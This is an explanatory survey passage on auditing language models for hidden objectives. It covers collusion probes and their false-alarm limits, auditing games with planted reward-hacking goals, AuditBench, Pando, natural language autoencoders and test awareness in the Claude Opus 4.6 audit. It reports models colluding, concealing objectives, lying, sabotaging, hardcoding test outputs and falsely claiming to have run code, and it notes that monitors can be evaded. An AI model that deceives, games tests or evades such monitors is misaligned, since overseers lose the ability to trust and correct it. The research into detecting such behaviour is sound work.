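As a monitor, the decision probe was weaker than these scores suggest. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of honest behaviour to its training data raised this to 45%, but adding more examples of joiners didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating in private for an honest purpose, so it seems to respond partly to private agreement of any kind.

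### A goal trained into the weights

The opposite experiment trains the goal into the model instead of giving it as an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained a small set of additional weights on the replies of colluders who had acted, with the instruction deleted from the context. They trained a second set in the same way on the replies of honest coordinators. Every agent received the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the collusive weights voted for the target 96% of the time, while those with the honest weights or the original model never did.

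The hard-negative probe had not been trained on any model altered in this way, but it separated the collusive agents from agents with the honest weights with an AUROC of 0.995. The decision probe reached 0.93, and classifiers that read the public messages scored 0.76 and 0.81. The hard-negative probe still reached 0.991 when the test used only messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. It must therefore respond to more than the wording of an instruction.

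It is less certain what the probe detects. As in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of a model that denied its hidden goal, the models being compared were trained differently, one on colluders' replies and the other on honest ones, so the probe might detect a trace of those replies instead of a goal. The decision probe is some evidence against this. But on the strictest selection of messages, which also excluded any written after a private argument for the target, its score fell to 0.67, with a margin of error that reached chance.

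The thresholds that had produced 1% false alarms in the main benchmark also failed to carry over. The hard-negative probe flagged every collusive run, but also 21% of runs with the honest weights and 28% of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

Mohsin and Rahman also erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, which lowered the colluders' success rate from 41% to 26%. When they erased a random direction instead, the rate was 43%. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The model apparently uses this direction when it colludes, but the direction isn't enough to cause collusion. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it represents an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, but note that they did not test this interpretation directly.

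A probe of this kind could help an operator who can't see how an agent acquired such a goal, for instance because an attacker inserted an instruction into a document the agent read. The probe isn't needed if the operator can read the brief in the agent's prompt.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector that reads the decision has to cope with the rarity of collusion. Let p be the share of episodes with collusion, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

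P(collusion | alarm) = r p / [r p + f (1 − p)].

The decision probe has a recall of 0.45 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one episode in 1,000 involved collusion, 100,000 episodes would include 100 collusive ones and 99,900 honest ones. The probe would catch 45 of the collusive episodes and wrongly flag 999 of the honest ones, so only about 4% of its 1,044 alarms would be real.

Even perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decision probe's recall was 0.24, which gives 24 real alarms and about 100 false ones. About 19% of the alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss about three-quarters of the collusion.

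The false-alarm rate in a real deployment could differ from the one in the benchmark, where 1,200 of the 1,900 negative episodes were designed to resemble collusion. It might be lower in a workplace where agents rarely coordinate in private, but a new task could raise it. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the hard-negative probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Resetting the threshold on honest episodes from the new task fixes this and doesn't require any examples of collusion. Colluders who know about the monitoring can also lower its recall at a fixed threshold.

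## Models trained to hide an objective

Mohsin and Rahman knew which goal they had trained into their colluding agents, and had trained their probe on examples of similar schemes. An auditor checking a new model before release usually has no such examples and may not know what kind of goal to look for.

Asking a model whether it has a hidden objective is unreliable, because it may lie or confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related behaviour. It falsely confessed on four, for example by agreeing that it had a goal it was not meant to disclose to users.

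Researchers practise on cases with a known answer by playing auditing games. One team trains a secret objective into a model. Other teams investigate the model without knowing the objective, and the first team grades their answers. Researchers call a model prepared this way a model organism.

### The 2025 game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model with a secret objective. The objective exploited the way companies train chatbots. During training, a second model, called the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgement, and high-scoring answers become more likely. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

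The researchers planted the objective in four steps:

1. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette.
2. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these biases as real.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.
4. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

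The model also exploited biases it hadn't been trained to exploit. The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the information that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores in general.

Three of the four investigating teams could examine a sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, every team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. They had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

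The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward-model biases. They could then read the full list of biases or prompt the model for everything it had learned about them. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents describing what is wrong with the model.

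Some clues came from unusual prompts. When an investigator forced the model's answer to begin with a fake private note, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Having the model write the user's messages as well as its own also helped, because it had been trained to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Some teams also used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features. These features are meant to be easier to interpret than a language model's individual neurons, which rarely correspond to a single concept.

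The version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, has two layers. An encoder converts an activation vector h into feature values z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here f is a function such as max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. The matrices W and offsets b are learned. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a fixed offset.

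The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder learns from a large collection of its activations. If the directions all have length one, a common training objective is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

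Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (1.2, 1.6), and there are three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or from 2 of the third feature alone, with a penalty of 2λ. Training favours using the third feature alone because the penalty is lower.

The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers interpret a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by changing its value and observing the effect on the model (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). The name they give a feature is therefore a hypothesis. The list of features also omits anything the reconstruction leaves out.

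### What the features added to a search

The best-performing team gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model biases. At first, the researchers thought they had extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

A follow-up test used semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence, semantic search found the documents about reward-model biases equally well, without using the model's activations. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the feature may have responded only to that shared topic.

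In another comparison, the autoencoder was more informative than a search of the training data. Searching with a recipe for a chocolate omelette returned only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is evidence that the model used information about the biases. Anthropic still concluded that the work didn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

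*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly effective intervention. Its three planted objectives included promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the associated features reduced the average rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to zero in two models. But the researchers had trained each autoencoder on transcripts that displayed the objective. The result is good evidence that the features influence behaviour, but weak evidence that an auditor who didn't know the objective would have found them.

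### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated investigator

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the model's hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) used AI agents instead, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model for others to test. But results from one model may not apply to others.

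In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on 40,000 documents that described it.

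Many of these models readily confessed to the planted behaviour, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method trained the model on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of suppressing confessions gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers added one tool at a time to measure each tool's effect. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

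| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's message in many contexts | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Forces the openings of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | Leave the investigator to write each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
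| Petri | Supplies summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds an "honesty" vector to the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns all the results. The techniques made little difference without scaffolding, so the gain came mainly from automatically generating many different prompts.

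The white-box tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as the last one and lists the words it would predict. They also included activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions in ordinary sentences about another model's activations. The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

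| Behaviour planted through | Confessions suppressed through | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited conversations | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Conversations | Edited conversations | About the same, near 34% |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The success of scaffolded text completion, the best-performing black-box tool, also depended heavily on the type of training. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are equal in size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. Continuing plain text is close to reproducing training documents, so the tool may have recovered the material used to plant the behaviour. On the hardest group, trained on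 conversations and with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned. It gives a success rate of 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the best tool tested by Sheshadri and colleagues reached 58.0%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

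### Why a useful clue may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could reveal relevant evidence without helping the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator underused the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, it never used the tool. When it could set the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

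Other tools distracted the investigator. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. With Petri's summaries available, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

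An investigator can have a good clue and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the tests' expected answers. One of its active features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would recognise the connection, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for it. The investigator also misread clues in ordinary text. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for excessive agreement with the user.

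In other cases, the investigator followed a clue successfully. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version whose confessions had been edited out. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two simpler methods, scaffolded text completion and prefilling, led to 15 each.

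Claude Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. A stronger investigator should choose prompts and interpret features better, but it would still need a way to distinguish real confessions from false ones.

### When internals add something to ten queries

In an open-ended investigation, it's hard to tell whether a white-box tool failed because it provided no useful information or because the agent misused it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a narrower test in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. The rule was a decision tree that depended on one to four of the ten fields in each case, such as price, colour and mileage.

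They also varied how the models were trained to explain their decisions. A third of the models gave truthful explanations, a third gave confident explanations based on the wrong fields, and a third received no training in explaining themselves. One model labelled a request a policy violation because oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70. A truthful explanation would give those reasons, while a misleading one might cite the user's trust score.

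The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten cases with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool for the same cases. It inferred a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that the rule predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
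|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| None, with a program voting among possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for its reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they weren't, gradients and the related method RelP improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points, while the other tools made little difference.

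A simple program also did well without access to the models' internals. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten known decisions and took a majority vote among them. The program was written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which gave it an advantage. It came close to RelP, and almost matched it on models with misleading explanations, so much of the apparent benefit of white-box access could come from better analysis of the same ten decisions.

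Internals were more useful for identifying which fields mattered. On models without explanation training, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the relevant fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, while the tree-voting program reached 68.0%. Knowing the fields isn't enough to predict every decision, because a tree with four fields has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 decision points and ten examples rarely settle all of them. RelP's accuracy advantage was largest with few examples, at about 10 points with three.

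Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the ten known decisions, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For an ideal investigator,

gain in accuracy ≤ √[½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)],

where I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, the gain is zero. For an ideal investigator, the gain can't be negative either, because it can ignore a useless tool. A real one may not, as the results of honesty steering demonstrated.

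The researchers then compared each tool's scores for the fields with the true rules. Whether a field was part of the rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores, after accounting for which field it was and what value it had. For the logit lens the figure was 2.3%, and for the autoencoders at most 2.1%. The logit lens's scores mostly depended on which field was being scored. The model represents a car's colour whether or not colour affects its decision, so finding a field represented in the model doesn't show that the model uses it.

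An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations of the investigator. The best variation improved accuracy by only one or two points over RelP, and the agent found no new source of information in the activations.

### Training a small part of the model

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to display it openly than a model without one. To test for such a tendency, they fine-tuned (further trained) each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allowed only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters to change.

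If every parameter can change, almost any model learns the behaviour, and if too few can, none does. In between, typically at 3% to 25%, the hidden tendency makes a difference. The researchers measure this with

R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is a judge's score for the behaviour after training a fraction p of the parameters, and e(1) is the score after training all of them. An R near 1 means that the small fraction was almost enough.

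The researchers first made five models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. For each one, they trained a control on the same questions with good answers. They tried ten attacks, including forcing the first words of the answer, but couldn't distinguish the models from their controls. After they fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model showed its bad behaviour more strongly than its control did.

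The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3 14B model they came from. All seven had learned their behaviour from conversations and undergone KTO, the combination that was hardest to audit in the Llama versions. The fine-tuning examples were related to the planted behaviours but not identical to them. For the model that was sceptical of AI legislation, the examples involved dismissing safety checks and urging companies to release powerful models quickly.

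This success rate is hard to compare with the earlier ones. The seven models were selected because, before fine-tuning, their hidden behaviour was clearly stronger than the ordinary model's. They may also have learned the new examples faster because they had already trained on the same topic, whether or not they still had the hidden tendency. The controls in the first experiment address this possibility, but the AuditBench comparison has no equivalent control. A model trained on neutral conversations about AI legislation would provide one.

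The method has also detected behaviours that nobody planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

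An auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write the examples, so this method can't replace an open-ended investigation. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured its false-positive or false-negative rates or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

A tool that scores well on models with planted goals may not find a goal that arose in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model intensively on one topic, which may leave unusually clear traces.

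In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. White-box tools' success at finding the quirks still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

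More realistic methods of planting a quirk often made it harder to find. One method mixed examples of the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, and the resulting models were among the hardest to interpret. In another test, the researchers trained fresh models on the outputs of models with a planted quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on these copies, compared with 41.1% for models that had the quirk planted directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the planting data may leave a detectable trace that the copies lack.

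Most of the best results also relied on comparing the model with the planted objective to its original version. Auditors of frontier models often don't have a version without the suspected behaviour. The models were small, at about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that *Pando*'s released models had lost some general ability. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from its reasoning. The researchers retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most ability, so its poor result in *Pando* may partly reflect damage from the training. Among the researchers' own models with planted medical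 biases, however, those closer to the original revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted model keeps its general abilities and natural style, and propose a simple repair:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted,

where W stands for the model's weights and q sets how much of the planting to keep. In one example, q = 0.8 preserved the bias almost fully. Lower values restored more of the model's medical accuracy but eventually weakened the bias.

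Planting a hidden objective can also introduce unintended faults. An error in AuditBench's training data made some models write imaginary replies from the user, which appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If the investigator reported any quirk that the researchers had missed, it would count as a wrong guess.

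The main argument for planted behaviours is that auditors can be scored on whether they find them. When an auditor finds no hidden goal in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there was one to find. Behaviours discovered by other means, such as Qwen's false claims about code, provide some independent tests, but only of behaviours that someone has already found. Planted objectives also aren't necessarily far-fetched. OpenAI reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what their grader would reward. This resembles the objective in Anthropic's game, although the model in that game hid it.

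Zhong and colleagues argue that models with planted behaviours offer favourable test conditions, so a tool that fails on them is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This holds only if planting a behaviour doesn't make it harder to detect, which Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt. A tool's success or failure is more convincing when it holds across several ways of planting the behaviour at the same strength.

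Researchers can also use models with planted objectives to test a complete audit instead of a single tool. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried Anthropic's release checks on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so in that respect the test was much easier than AuditBench.

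But it included models with nothing to find, whereas every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. The AuditBench investigator also always submits ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Auditing the original Llama model with the same procedure, but allowing "nothing found" as an answer, would be a simple way to measure this.

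## Translating activations into text in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Treutlein and colleagues knew which models their auditors should flag, because they had trained the sabotaging models themselves. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, nobody knew what there was to find. The auditors had transcripts of the model behaving oddly but, at first, only vague ideas about why, so they had nothing specific to train a probe on.

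The auditors therefore used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains the method and its role in the audit. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. The compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature values, so people can read it directly.

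### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, the target, which stays frozen. They handle each activation in three steps:

1. The target reads some text. Researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and rescale it to length one.
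2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one word's usual input. It writes a description z without seeing the text that the target was reading.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the chosen one, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.

Training reduces the average squared error, E‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't change by small amounts, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely.

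The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from h̄ were 0.8 and the average error 0.3, the FVE would be 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations still lacked 20–40% of the variation.

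The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target and need training before reinforcement learning, because a verbalizer that has never received an internal activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. In early experiments without this step, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

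### Why a good score doesn't make a description true

The training objective does not reward truth. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description only has to identify the activation, which a false sentence can do as well as a true one. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't name. If a verbalizer tends to mention that chronicle whenever the subject is Korean history, the reconstructor can learn what the name stands for and rebuild the activation accurately.

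*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how far this can go, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims in the trained NLAs' descriptions fitted the text. The table also includes their figures for Anthropic's NLA, which a different judge scored.

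| NLA | FVE | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, usual start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% of claims about themes, 28% about names, 24% about details |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed almost as well while getting nearly everything wrong. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary Qwen NLA less accurate: before it, 21% of that NLA's claims fitted the text. The NLA that started from falsehoods could still reconstruct well partly because Claude, even when told to invent, almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score therefore seems to come from identifying that word, so the other paragraphs can be wrong without lowering it much.

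Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar pattern in three open models. As reconstruction improved during training, the descriptions became more informative, but unsupported claims and badly written passages also increased. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of claims. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, when a source sentence gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description correctly conveyed that the sentence was about someone's real name but gave three incorrect names.

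The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. With activations and estimates of length one, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z might describe. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations instead of only their average. It kept most of the gain in information and slowed the growth of invented detail, although it can still reward unsupported wording.

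The two models could also communicate through a hidden code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE. But these tests would not expose a false statement that works as a label, such as the name of the wrong chronicle, because translation would preserve it.

They found ways to judge which claims deserve more trust. Claims about the general theme are true more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. They tested all of this on claims about the model's input text, which anyone can verify. Auditors are more interested in claims about what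 the model was computing, and there is no direct evidence that the same patterns hold for those.

### Replies in the wrong language

The audit's clearest debugging success involved a problem in early versions of Opus 4.6, which occasionally responded in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English.

In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. To test whether the word caused the switch, the researchers replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

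They then searched for language names in the descriptions from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared repeatedly, well before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbalizer wasn't simply prone to mentioning languages.

This pattern suggested that training may have rewarded the model for guessing a native language from cues that were too weak. This could happen if someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such pairs and found them.

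Of the three checks, only the search for names of languages relied on the NLA's descriptions. The replacement test used only the model's replies, and anyone with access to the data can inspect the faulty pairs. To prove that the pairs caused the fault, a developer would remove them, retrain the model and check that the switching stopped. An engineer might have thought of searching for mismatched languages from the symptom alone, but the descriptions made that search more obvious. They showed that the model had settled on a language early, which pointed away from a fault in how it wrote its replies.

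In a second case, which concerned honesty, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Judging by the transcript alone, this could have been deliberate concealment. According to the descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before the tool replied, and references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. They checked the early calculation with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

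### Changing the description to change the output

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. One test used a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, so that "carrots" became "cheese" and "habit" became "house". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference, Δ, to steer the model:

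h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

This result might only show that a direction built from a text that repeatedly mentions mice makes the word "mouse" more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions at one token of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than steering with a random vector. The edit reversed the information about the reward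 without naming a new answer, so the model must have used that information to choose its number.

The behaviour was fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the effect didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the service. In the poem, replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The edits are evidence only for the claims they altered, and other parts of a description may be wrong. One description for the couplet quoted a line about "my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

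### Suspecting a test without saying so

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and explained why without mentioning a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

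To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and obtained a description for each token. A language model then labeled each description by whether it referred to a test or only described the task. Its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

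Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, such as deleting important files. It never voiced a suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

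Anthropic's own use of Claude for programming is a closer comparison for the two coding tests than ordinary chat. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from that use, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so the gap between real coding work and the destructive-action test is less certain than the gap between 16% and 1% suggests.

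The percentages also depend on the rule that a transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If descriptions were independent, 16% of transcripts would count even if only about one description in 290 mentioned a test. Sampling more tokens would raise every figure. The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long rarely included the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% confident it is being tested.

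Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so they checked whether the measure moved when the belief should. Besides comparing tests with real use, they tried two changes:

- They added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. In all six evaluations where they tried both, the measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were within the margin of error.

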